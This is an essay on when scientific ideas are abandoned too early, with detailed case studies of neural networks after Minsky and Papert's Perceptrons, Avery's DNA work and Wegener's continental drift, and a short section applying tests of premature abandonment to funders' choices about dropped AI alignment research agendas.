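# Premature abandonment and later vindication of scientific ideas, and what they suggest about dropped AI alignment agendas

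## What it means to abandon an idea too early

Scientists often drop ideas, usually for good reason. Occasionally a dropped idea later succeeds, and people ask whether the field gave up on it too early. The question matters because researchers and funders have to pass over most ideas, and they have to choose which ones before anyone knows what would have worked.

Three cases come up often. Neural networks, computer programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, lost much of their support after 1969 and now underlie nearly all advanced AI. Most geologists rejected continental drift, Alfred Wegener's 1912 proposal that the continents move, until evidence from the sea floor changed their minds in the 1960s. Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises, was out of favour with most statisticians for much of the twentieth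 century and spread widely once computers could do its calculations. Writers usually use such cases to warn against conformity. *The puzzle of scientific progress*, for instance, cites Wegener and John Snow, who argued that contaminated water spread cholera, as proof that resistance to disruptive ideas keeps recurring. Such resistance may keep recurring, but it is different from premature abandonment, which is much harder to establish.

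An idea is abandoned when most researchers and funders drop it while the question it addressed is still open. Abandonment is premature if continued work would have brought success sooner and people at the time had reason to expect that. A dropped idea is revived when work on it resumes, whether or not that work succeeds. It is vindicated if the revived idea, or a recognisable part of it, becomes accepted or widely used because it works.

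### How work on an idea ends

Researchers sometimes drop an idea because experiments refute it. In the 1960s, chemists in several countries studied "polywater", supposedly a new form of water, until analysis showed that impurities caused the samples' odd properties. Researchers may also drop an idea because a rival works better. Engineers moved from analogue to digital computers because digital machines became cheaper and more flexible, though nobody had refuted analogue computing. Other ideas only seem to have been abandoned, because the work continues under another name. Few people now call themselves cyberneticists, but control engineers and roboticists still work on the feedback systems that the field was founded to study in the 1940s.

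Work can also stop because money or people run out, even though the idea may be sound. *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (Stent, 1972) retells a related experience of the chemist Michael Polanyi. Between 1914 and 1916, Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. It assumed that the pull on a gas molecule depends only on the molecule's position, not on the other molecules around it. He had strong experimental evidence, but physicists had just discovered how large a part electrical forces play in matter, and an electrical attraction did not fit his assumption. The leading authorities found the theory ridiculous. Polanyi believed that defending it would have ended his career if he had not also published on more palatable subjects.

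Polanyi's theory also lacked an enabling condition, meaning something outside the idea, such as computing power, data or an instrument, that it needed to succeed. He needed a new theory of cohesive forces, built on quantum mechanics, which only in the 1930s made it conceivable that gas molecules behave as his experiments indicated. Even then, according to Stent, his theory was regarded as a crackpot idea until its rediscovery in the 1950s. It seems that the missing physics held the theory back for about fifteen years, and that nobody was willing to re-examine it for the next two decades.

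These endings call for different responses. More money would not help polywater, but it may be enough to revive an idea that was dropped for lack of funding. If an enabling condition is missing, it often makes sense to watch for that condition and spend little in the meantime.

### Four tests

A charge of premature abandonment has to survive four questions:

- (a) Did most people stop while the question was open?
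- (b) Is the later success the same idea?
- (c) Would continued work have brought success sooner?
- (d) Could people at the time have known?

Test (a) excludes ideas that never had a following. Bibliometricians, who study patterns of citation, call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts attention. One example in *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* (van Raan and Winnink, 2017) is a 2001 paper on a metal oxide for sodium-ion batteries, which no other paper cited for ten years. The work was neglected rather than abandoned, because no group of researchers had taken it up and then dropped it.

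Test (b) is needed because an idea can keep its name while its content changes. Today's neural networks, plate tectonics and computer-based Bayesian methods all differ from what earlier scientists turned down, so someone has to judge whether the part that succeeded is the part that the critics rejected.

Test (c) concerns a history that did not happen, so the answer is always partly a guess. Knowing the idea's enabling conditions helps to constrain that guess. If a missing condition arrives from another field on its own schedule, extra years of work on the idea achieve little, unless that work would have made the condition arrive sooner. By this standard, more work on Polanyi's theory might have achieved little in 1920 but could well have saved a decade in 1938.

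People argue most about test (d), because hindsight makes everything look foreseeable. *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986), by the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, comes closest to a worked-out standard. They discuss discoveries that look, in retrospect, as if scientists could have made them earlier. Their main case is bacterial sex, the exchange of genes between bacteria, which Lederberg had helped to discover. They ask whether earlier methods were good enough to make the discovery, and whether scientists at the time could have understood it and seen its implications. Both questions also apply to abandoned ideas, except that in those cases somebody had already proposed the idea and others had considered it and dropped it.

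Sometimes even the inventors would fail test (d). Richard Ernst won the 1991 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work that began with a faster way of running nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique for studying molecules with radio waves. The *Journal of Chemical Physics* rejected the key paper twice, and the instrument maker Varian was reluctant to build a machine that used the method. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) reports that Ernst later admitted the inventors themselves had not foreseen how far it would change the field.

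An idea can pass test (c) and fail test (d), meaning that work on it would have paid off but nobody could have known this at the time. Dropping such an idea is bad luck, and doesn't show that anyone judged badly. People can also have "reason to expect success" without believing the idea is true. Philosophers call an idea pursuit-worthy if it merits work, even when its truth is in doubt.

### Stent's premature discoveries

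The word "premature" already has a settled meaning in this literature, different from the one used here. It goes back to a microbiologist's letter complaining that Stent had left Oswald Avery out of a retrospective essay on molecular genetics. In 1944 Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty had shown that genes are made of DNA. They worked with pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Its normal strain has a smooth capsule that protects it from the body's defences, and a harmless mutant strain lacks the capsule. Mixing an extract of the normal strain with the mutants restored some mutants' ability to make a capsule. Avery purified the active substance in the extract and found that it was DNA.

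Stent conceded the omission but argued that molecular genetics had not grown out of this proof, since geneticists could do little with it for years. His best evidence is a 1950 symposium marking fifty years of genetics. Only one of the twenty essayists gave Avery's result more than a passing mention, and that essayist, a colleague of Avery's, doubted that the active substance was pure DNA. Hermann Muller, then the leading theorist of the gene, wrote about the nature of the gene without mentioning Avery or DNA.

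Stent's explanation is that the discovery was premature, meaning that no series of simple logical steps could connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge. DNA is built from four kinds of unit, and well into the 1930s chemists thought that each molecule contained just one of each. Even after they learned that the molecule is enormous, they pictured the four units repeating in regular order, which would make DNA as monotonous as starch and no more able to carry information. Proteins vary greatly, so biologists thought that they carried hereditary information. Avery saw the difficulty himself and wrote that the chemical basis of DNA's specificity was still undetermined.

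By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that DNA's four units occur in unequal amounts and that their proportions differ from species to species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 per cent of the viral DNA enters the cell and at least 80 per cent of the protein stays outside. Within months biologists were speculating about a genetic code.

According to *History of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology* (1970), a report of a conference held that May, some had dismissed Stent's idea of prematurity as a tautology that only restates the fact that nobody took notice. He answered that the missing logical steps give a criterion separate from the reception. This seems right, since one can look for the missing steps without knowing whether a claim will later be vindicated. Stent did so with claims of his own day. Some psychologists had reported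 that they could transfer a memory by injecting an untrained animal with tissue extract from a trained one. Few neurophysiologists checked, and Stent thought this reasonable, because nothing then known about the brain could make sense of the result even if it were true. He said the same of extrasensory perception. His criterion therefore covers both DNA and telepathy, so it cannot be used to predict which premature ideas will prove correct.

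The Avery case is also less clear-cut than Stent makes it. If the obstacle was the view of DNA as a monotonous molecule, that view was gone by 1950, yet geneticists still waited for a second experiment. Chargaff said he had turned to DNA because of Avery's paper, which suggests that at least one chemist could build on it. Stent himself, who joined a group working on bacterial viruses in 1948, wondered how his career would have gone had he been astute enough to infer from Avery's work that DNA was the genetic material of those viruses too. That regret makes sense only if the inference was possible at the time. Lederberg was also unconvinced by Stent's argument, and sent *Scientific American* a reply on the "alleged 'prematurity'" of Avery's work, which the magazine did not publish.

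Nobody abandoned Avery's idea. Geneticists discussed it, chemists went on analysing DNA, and the question was settled eight years later, so the case fails test (a). More generally, if contemporaries had no way to connect a finding to what they knew, they probably had little reason to expect further work on it to succeed, and such a case also fails test (d). So the better Stent's label fits a case, the weaker the charge of premature abandonment. Stent even defended the neglect. According to the description of Ernest Hook's collection *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, Stent believed that a community that took up every such claim would be overwhelmed by false leads. Polanyi agreed, despite what had happened to him. He thought that science needs a dominant view of nature and a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts it.

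### Why scientists resist

Scientists also reject ideas for reasons that have less to do with logic. The sociologist Bernard Barber drew up the classic list of these in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961). He observed that scholars had written a great deal about opposition to science from churches and ideologues, but very little about opposition from scientists themselves. He divided the sources of scientists' resistance into cultural and social ones.

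The cultural sources of resistance are scientists' existing theories, their views about proper method (a distaste for mathematics, say, or an insistence on mechanical models) and their religious convictions. One social source is professional standing. Barber describes a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that reached the British Association without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Specialists also resist outsiders, and older scientists resist younger ones. Rival schools reject each other's results, and learned societies and journals protect established views.

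Later writers have added more mundane causes. *Delayed Recognition* (Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko, 2021) lists eight causes, including the volume of published work, authors who explain their work badly, and too little promotion.

The missing logical steps that Stent described belong with the first of Barber's cultural sources, and he resisted social explanations for his own examples. He preferred to explain the neglect of Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity by pointing out that nobody had yet described the behaviour of chromosomes and that biologists of the day were unfamiliar with statistics. A common social explanation is that Mendel was a modest monk in a remote monastery. The disagreement matters for test (d). Scientists who turn away from an idea because it conflicts with well-supported knowledge may be reasoning well. The charge of premature abandonment is much more likely to hold when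 they turn away because the idea's author is young or comes from the wrong department, since the evidence for the idea may have been good enough all along.

Scientists often persist with ideas that meet resistance. Campanario gathered accounts of 19 future Nobel laureates whose discoveries met scepticism and 24 who had trouble with journal editors or referees. In 1937 *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's first report on the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells obtain energy, because it already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks. Krebs sent the paper to another journal, which printed it within two months. A biochemical journal rejected Arne Tiselius's paper on separating proteins with an electric field as too "physical", but the paper drew many requests for copies when it appeared elsewhere. These rejections caused delay and annoyance but hardly interrupted the research.

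### Alignment agendas and the funder's problem

An alignment agenda is a connected line of research meant to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Researchers have started many agendas and dropped some while the problem was still unsolved. If a foundation or laboratory funds the revival of an agenda that was rightly dropped, it wastes money and, more seriously, the time of researchers who could have done something else. If it leaves a sound one alone, a method that would have worked may not be ready when developers need it.

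The funder cannot use tests (b) and (c), because they refer to a later success that has not happened when the funder decides. Test (a) requires some counting of people and grants. That leaves a forward-looking version of test (d): is there reason now to expect that more work would succeed? The funder can start with how the work ended. Someone may have shown that the approach cannot work, its researchers may have found quicker results elsewhere, or a grant may have run out. The same research may be continuing inside a company under a different name, in which case there is nothing to revive. Or the agenda may have needed more capable models than existed when people left it, and the funder can check whether such models exist now.

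## How far neural networks were abandoned after 1969

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Perceptrons*, a book proving that simple neural networks cannot solve some very easy problems. The proofs are correct, but the standard story of what followed is partly wrong. In that story, researchers gave up on neural networks until a better training method revived the approach in 1986. The errors affect two of the tests: whether most people stopped while the question was open, and whether continued work would have brought success sooner.

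### The perceptron and the XOR problem

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, began work on the perceptron in 1957. Its basic part is a unit that takes several inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds the results. The unit outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, θ, and 0 otherwise. A unit with inputs x1 and x2 and weights w1 and w2 therefore outputs 1 exactly when w1x1 + w2x2 > θ. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, for example, it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

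The unit learns from examples with known answers. A correct output changes nothing. If the unit outputs 0 when the answer is 1, the learning rule adds a small amount to the weight of every active input and lowers the threshold by the same amount. If it outputs 1 when the answer is 0, the rule does the reverse. In symbols, each weight changes by η(t − y)x, where t is the right answer, y the output, x the input and η a small positive number. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights and threshold gets every example right, the rule finds one after a finite number of corrections.

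Olazaran's (1991) doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, draws on interviews with many of the people involved and describes how the perceptron became famous. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, held a press conference. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer, and it correctly identified whether a square lay on the left or the right of its field in 97 trials out of 100. The *New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. But the perceptron treated two images as alike only if they covered mostly the same points, so it could not recognise that a square on the left and a square on the right had the same shape. Rosenblatt admitted this in print.

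A single unit also has a stricter limit. The exclusive-or function, XOR, is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, a unit would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0, 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1, 0 must give 1, so w1 > θ.
- Inputs 0, 1 must give 1, so w2 > θ.
- Inputs 1, 1 must give 0, so w1 + w2 ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w1 + w2 > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No suitable weights exist, so no learning rule can find them.

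Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output lets the network compute XOR. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The two inputs also feed the output unit directly, with weights of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. Engineers knew this years before 1969. J. K. Hawkins used XOR as an example in a 1961 review and explained that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had a general method for training the layers in between.

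### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons more powerful than a single unit. They allowed any number of intermediate units between the image and the output unit, each computing a fixed function of some of the image's points. Training changed only the weights between these units and the output unit. They called the largest number of points feeding any one intermediate unit the "order" of the perceptron. A perceptron of low order combines many pieces of local information to reach a decision, which was much of its appeal.

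Their theorem on parity generalises the XOR result. Parity is whether the number of active points is odd or even. To compute it for an image of n points, a perceptron needs at least one intermediate unit that receives all n points. The proof relies on the fact that rearranging the points does not change their parity, so the perceptron's weighted sum can be averaged over all rearrangements and still give the right answers. The averaged sum is a polynomial in m, the number of active points, and its degree is at most the largest number of points that any intermediate unit receives. The sum must be above the threshold when m is odd and not when m is even, so it switches sides n times as m goes from 0 to n, which requires a polynomial of degree at least n.

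They also proved that the order needed to detect connectedness, meaning whether all the active points form a single piece, grows without limit as the image gets larger. When each intermediate unit receives only the points inside a small circle, the proof repeats the XOR argument. Suppose a long figure is in two pieces, and its ends are too far apart for any one circle to contain both. Altering either end joins the pieces, but altering both leaves two pieces again. Let s be the amount by which the weighted sum exceeds the threshold for the original figure, and let a and b be the changes to that sum from altering each end. To classify all four figures correctly, the perceptron must satisfy s ≤ 0, s + a > 0, s + b > 0 and s + a + b ≤ 0. Adding the middle two gives s + a + b > −s, and −s is at least 0, which contradicts the last condition. Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer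 program handles both problems easily.

None of this applies to networks whose intermediate layers also learn. On those, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* compares the theorems with the less careful conclusions that the field drew from them. In one of its examples, the fact that nobody knew an efficient way to train multilayer networks in 1969 became the belief that no such method existed.

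David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people cannot see the parity of a large set of dots either. He added that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single-layer machine as a first step. Both points were fair, but he had no method for training machines with more layers.

### Who left and who stayed

Two of the three main American projects had closed before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had worked for years on networks with more than one adjustable layer, but Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 he turned to adaptive filters, which use the learning rule his group had developed for neural networks. Engineers later built these filters into modems and long-distance telephone lines to cancel echoes. The group at Stanford Research Institute (SRI)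 failed at the same problem and ran short of money. By 1966 it had switched to building a robot with symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. Rosenblatt, who led the third project, continued until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

The campaign against neural networks also started before the book. Minsky argued with Rosenblatt at conferences from the late 1950s and published his criticisms in 1961. He and Papert decided on their study around 1963, partly to stop money going to perceptrons. Minsky recalled that people were getting worried by 1965, because perceptron groups wanted funds for bigger machines and did not seem to be making progress. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research. Minsky also occasionally consulted for SRI, and when the group there changed direction, it hired one of his former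 students to teach its members the programming language of symbolic AI.

It is hard to say how much the campaign mattered. Olazaran's interviewees confirmed that Minsky's arguments had affected the field by the mid-1960s. But Widrow and the SRI researchers said a main reason they left was that they had failed to train multilayer networks, which would have happened even without Minsky's arguments.

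Funding figures are patchy. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, said ONR could give forty or fifty thousand dollars, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA backed symbolic AI and, according to a report by J. M. Brady, supplied about 75 per cent of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. Denicoff was certain that well before 1969 Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums. But in a 1971 tribute, a colleague at Cornell said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently. He blamed the loss on the Mansfield amendment, which restricted military money to research of direct military relevance. American science funding had been growing more slowly since about 1965, so perceptron research would probably have struggled for money even if nobody had campaigned against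 it.

Outside this small American circle, work continued. Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, developed networks that learn without being given the right answers. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland worked on associative memory, in which a network recalls a whole pattern from part of it. In Japan, Shun'ichi Amari worked on the mathematics of learning, and Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a layered shape-recognition network whose design anticipated later image-recognition systems. In his 1973 report on AI to the British research council, James Lighthill treated computer models of the nervous system as one of the field's three main areas. Minsky was therefore wrong to say in 1981 that ten years had gone by "without another significant paper".

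Nobody has a reliable count of the people involved. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1969 of perhaps a hundred groups, but Minsky later spoke of thousands of projects. Olazaran names twelve researchers who were active in the 1970s and warns that the list is incomplete. David Rumelhart, who helped lead the revival, remembered them as isolated from one another and barely visible to the rest of AI. Neural networks therefore pass test (a) as a way of building intelligent machines in the United States, where most researchers had stopped working on them and the main funder had stopped supporting them while the question of multilayer networks was still open. Researchers, especially in Europe and Japan, never stopped using them to model the brain.

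### The official history

If most of the researchers who left the field had gone by 1966, we need to explain why a 1969 book is credited with driving them out. Olazaran argued in a 1996 paper that the story of a decisive refutation was an "official" history, produced as symbolic AI established itself and needed to justify its authority and its share of funding. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that the book had put a stop to papers on perceptrons.

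After the revival, people rewrote the history. Papert complained in 1988 that people in AI had appropriated *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were universally bad, when more than half of the book reported things that perceptrons could do. Supporters of neural networks still kept parts of the old version. A 1988 DARPA study directed by Widrow repeated the claims that the perceptron had failed on XOR and that the agency had therefore largely abandoned the field. This story was useful to people seeking funding because it described a famous obstacle that researchers had since overcome.

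An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) discusses the difference between this official history and the argument specialists actually had, and surveys how common the official version remains in commentary on AI. ARPA funded symbolic AI for much of the decade and a half after the book appeared, so the popular claim that the book ended all AI research for that period cannot be right.

Olazaran goes too far in denying that the critics had a technically superior case. He follows a school of sociology which holds that evidence alone never settles a controversy. He argues persuasively that theorems about fixed intermediate units gave no logical reason to drop neural networks as a whole. But his own interviews show researchers leaving because they could not train the networks they needed, while symbolic programs were producing results. Their judgement about the prospects of neural networks was not unreasonable.

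Minsky never accepted the revised history. In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in January 2011, he called it a "false rumor" that a different way of training had overcome the limitations. He was right that the theorems still hold, but we can infer little from them about how useful a network can be on other tasks.

### Back-propagation and the revival

Researchers in the 1960s had no way to work out how much each hidden unit had contributed to an error. Rosenblatt had the basic idea in 1962, when he described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" that passed corrections from the output back towards the input. But his units switched abruptly from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a tiny change in a weight usually left the output unchanged, and researchers could not use calculus to find which way to adjust the weight.

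Modern back-propagation replaces the switch with a smooth S-shaped curve. An output unit with output y and target t gets the error signal y(1 − y)(t − y). A hidden unit with output h gets h(1 − h) times the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection to that unit. Each weight then changes by the product of a small constant, the input it carries, and the error signal of the unit it leads into. Repeating these steps over many examples gradually reduces the total error.

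Several researchers had proposed ways to train multilayer networks before 1969. *Historical Context and Timeline* lists a 1965 technique by Ivakhnenko and Lapa for training networks one layer at a time, and a 1967 proposal by Amari to train multilayer networks by gradient descent, which reduces error in small steps and is also used with back-propagation. Few Western researchers knew of Amari's proposal. Control engineers were using similar mathematics in the 1960s.

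Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, came closest to changing the outcome. He told Olazaran that he took his idea for training multilayer perceptrons to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and that Minsky found it unpromising. Minsky confirmed that he had known of it and had not thought it practical. According to Werbos, his thesis committee told him that training a multilayer perceptron was not important enough for a doctorate, so in his 1974 thesis he applied the method to a political scientist's model of nationalism. He proposed a neural network project again in the early 1980s but still found no support.

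By then interest was returning. Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson brought scattered researchers together at La Jolla, California, in 1979, and a research group formed at the university there in 1981. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version of back-propagation that caught on. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had independently developed similar techniques. The first large conference, in 1987, attracted 1,500 people, and the next attracted 2,200. DARPA was more cautious. After its study it received a proposal for $390 million over eight years but approved $33 million over 28 months.

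### The second lean period and 2012

Enthusiasm for neural networks faded again in the mid-1990s. Networks with many layers were hard to train because the error signal tended to shrink towards zero as it passed back through them. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by finding the widest possible gap between them, often did as well on the small data sets of the time and had a clearer mathematical theory. Many machine-learning researchers switched to them.

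This decline was milder than the first. Neural networks had become unfashionable, but calling them abandoned would be an exaggeration. Banks were using LeCun's networks to read handwritten cheques. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, which companies later used for speech recognition and translation. From 2004 the Canadian CIFAR programme supported a small group of researchers.

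In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's first five guesses for about 15 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26 per cent for the next best team. The winning network had eight layers and about 60 million weights, and it learned by back-propagation. It used several newer techniques, including a simpler response curve that kept the error signal from shrinking. But it was also much larger than the networks of the 1980s, and it learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks.

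### Would steady funding have brought success sooner?

Papert, who wrote *Perceptrons* with Minsky, made the best case that the revival of neural networks could have come earlier. He wrote in 1988 that its influential demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease", because they ran on small computers. Minsky was more doubtful, telling Olazaran that back-propagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it.

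A rough calculation supports Papert on small networks. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes, with an error rate of about 5 per cent. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per connection for each image. The network had 64,660 connections and was trained on 23 passes through 7,291 images, so training took about 65 billion operations. The table compares this with the 2012 network, assuming that the fastest computer of 1970, the Control Data 7600, could sustain ten million operations a second.

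| | Digit reader, 1989 | Photograph classifier, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable weights | about 10,000 | about 60 million |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Operations in training | about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | about 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time on the fastest computer of 1970 | about 2 hours | about 1,500 years |

Few neural network researchers could have used a Control Data 7600. On a PDP-10, a more ordinary laboratory machine, training the digit reader would have taken about a week. A real project also needs many training runs, most of them unsuccessful, so the work would have been slow and expensive. It was still feasible, as was scanning and labelling seven thousand digits. If Werbos had found backers in 1971, someone might have built a useful digit reader by the late 1970s, about ten years early. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* estimates that the field's mistaken conclusions set it back by over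 a decade, which seems about right for results of this size.

The 2012 result almost certainly could not have been achieved much earlier. The computer of 1970 was about 100,000 times too slow and cost millions of dollars, while the two graphics cards used in 2012 cost about a thousand. The training photographs would have filled some 2,400 of the largest disk packs that IBM announced in 1970, and nobody could have collected a million digital photographs then. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, whom Olazaran quotes, estimated in 1987 that the cost of computing had fallen about tenfold every five years. At that rate, it would have fallen about 250-million-fold between 1970 and 2012. More money for neural networks would hardly have sped up this decline, because chip makers were serving much larger markets.

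The officials who had funded Rosenblatt's generation were sceptical too. Marshall Yovits of ONR thought that Rosenblatt had "lived in the wrong period" and that building him a large machine would have been pointless. Denicoff said he had often heard researchers insist that one more year, or one more million dollars, would have been enough. Events after 1986 support the officials' doubts, because researchers then had a training method, many colleagues and government money, and still needed 26 years to reach the ImageNet result. An earlier digit reader might have attracted people who would have shortened that wait, though nobody can say by how much.

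Steady support could have made more difference towards the end. At Sejnowski's rate, a thousand dollars' worth of computing in 2012 would have cost about $100,000 in 2002. The real cost was probably several times higher, because graphics cards made prices fall unusually fast near the end of that decade, but a large laboratory could have paid it. By 2002 the web also held many millions of photographs, although someone would have had to pay people to label them. Hardly anyone then believed a much bigger network was worth the expense. The mild decline of the 1990s may therefore have delayed the breakthrough by several years, while the more famous decline after 1969 probably delayed only smaller successes.

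## Whether rejecting continental drift was reasonable

People argue about continental drift mostly over test (d), whether geologists in the 1920s and 1930s had reason to expect the idea to succeed. Wegener, a German meteorologist, thought that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had since moved apart. American geologists rejected this almost unanimously. Some of the evidence that changed their minds in the 1960s was already in Wegener's book, but the rest came from instruments that nobody had in his lifetime.

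### Wegener's evidence

The theory that Wegener wanted to replace was already failing. Geologists had long thought that mountains formed because the Earth was cooling and shrinking, so that its surface wrinkled like the skin of a drying apple. In *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane* (*The Origin of Continents and Oceans*), Wegener (1920) calculated how much cooling it would take to form the Alps. Folding there had squeezed up to 1,200 kilometres of crust, or 3 per cent of the Earth's circumference, into a belt about 150 kilometres wide. Rock contracts by about 0.00125 per cent for each degree it cools, so the planet would have had to cool by some 2,400 degrees to produce just the most recent folding. Physicists had also found that radioactive elements in rocks give off heat, so the Earth might not be cooling at all.

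Gravity measurements had shown that the continents float on denser rock, a balance called isostasy. Scandinavia sank under the weight of its ice sheet and has been rising since the ice melted, by about a metre a century in Wegener's figures. Palaeontologists explained similar fossils in Africa and South America by supposing that a continent between them had sunk. In a 1912 passage that Scientific American gives in English, Wegener objected that a continent is too light to sink into the rock it floats on, so if land once joined Africa and South America, they must have moved apart.

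He supported this with four kinds of evidence:

- **Coastlines.** The two sides of the Atlantic fit together. Jacoby (2012), in *100 years of mobilism*, cites a letter of January 1911 in which Wegener pointed out that the fit is even better at the edge of the deep sea.
- **Fossils and living animals.** The small reptile *Mesosaurus* left remains only in southern Africa and South America. Discover's *Continental Drift* mentions another of his examples, the marsupials of Australia and South America, which even share parasites.
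- **Rock formations.** Folded mountains in South Africa line up with similar folds near Buenos Aires. Wegener compared this to fitting together a torn newspaper and finding that the lines of print run across the tear.
- **Ancient climates.** Coal in Alaska contains tropical plants, and glaciers left boulders in parts of Africa that are now hot, as *Alfred Wegener Introduces the Concept of Continental Drift* recounts.

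### The forces and the speed of Greenland

Wegener's explanation of what moved the continents was much weaker. He relied mainly on two forces. One was the "pole-flight force", which comes from the Earth's rotation, which makes the planet bulge at the equator and gives a floating continent a slight push towards it. The other was tidal drag, which he thought pushed the continents westward.

The pole-flight force exists, but it is only about a millionth of a continent's weight. It would make a continent 5,000 kilometres long press on whatever lay ahead about as hard as five metres of rock press on the ground below. Wegener needed moving continents to raise mountains thousands of metres high, which takes roughly a thousand times more pressure. Tidal drag is weaker still. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that tides strong enough to move the continents would stop the Earth's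 rotation within about a year. He also argued from earthquake waves that the rock under the continents was too stiff for them to move through.

Later measurements did not support Wegener's direct evidence for drift either. He had called a change in longitude across the Atlantic the decisive test (*experimentum crucis*) of his theory, and in 1920 he announced that a Danish expedition had brilliantly confirmed it for Greenland. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (1939) quotes Professor Nørlund, director of the Danish Geodetic Survey, who replied that Wegener had calculated a speed of about 20 metres a year from old observations made with primitive instruments. When the Survey measured the longitude of one pillar on the west coast in 1927 and again in 1936, it found practically no change.

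According to AlphaGalileo's *Greenland is shrinking slightly and drifting slowly towards northwest*, Greenland has moved about 2 centimetres a year over the past two decades. Wegener was estimating the change in its distance from Europe, which is a slightly different quantity, but his figure was plainly about a thousand times too high. The Danish surveyors' result ruled out Wegener's speed, but they could not have detected the real one. At 2 centimetres a year, Greenland would have moved 18 centimetres between their two measurements. They found longitude by timing the stars, and the Earth's surface at that latitude turns through about 200 metres a second, so they would have had to detect a difference of less than a thousandth of a second.

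### Why geologists said no

Textbooks usually attribute the rejection of continental drift to the lack of a mechanism, as does Physics Today's *Continental drift* (2016). The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that this explanation is wrong. Her essay *Continental Drift* describes a lively international debate about mechanisms. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat periodically melts the rock beneath them, allowing small forces to move them. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer of rock below the crust.

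Oreskes gives three other reasons for the hostility in America. American geologists believed in weighing several hypotheses at once and staying close to observations, and they thought Wegener had started with his theory and then looked for support. They also relied on John Henry Pratt's version of isostasy, in which mountains stand high because the rock under them is less dense. American surveyors had used it to predict gravity across the United States with great precision. Drift implied that collisions thicken the crust, which fitted a rival version in which mountains have deep roots, like icebergs. Finally, geologists interpreted the past by analogy with the present, for instance by taking tropical fossils as a sign of tropical latitudes. Such inferences would be unreliable if continents and oceans had once been arranged differently.

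Oreskes's second reason is the most convincing, because it concerns a method that worked. But even if Pratt's version predicted gravity well, other versions could have done so too. Rollin Chamberlin is a counterexample to the first reason. His father had named the method of multiple working hypotheses, yet he published eighteen objections to Wegener. According to the philosopher Ronald Giere, he cared more about defending his father's theory of the Earth's origin than about following his father's method. Oreskes's reasons also cannot explain opposition outside the United States. Jeffreys, who was British, rejected drift, as did most geologists in Australia.

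The philosophers Erik Weber and Dunja Šešelja give a more careful version of the mechanism explanation, saying that accepted physics made Wegener's theory implausible (quoted in Pellegrini 2022, *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*). This differs from objecting that the theory had no mechanism, since people accept many facts before they can explain them. It fairly describes the problem with Wegener's own forces, but it applies less well to Holmes's proposal, which did not depend on them.

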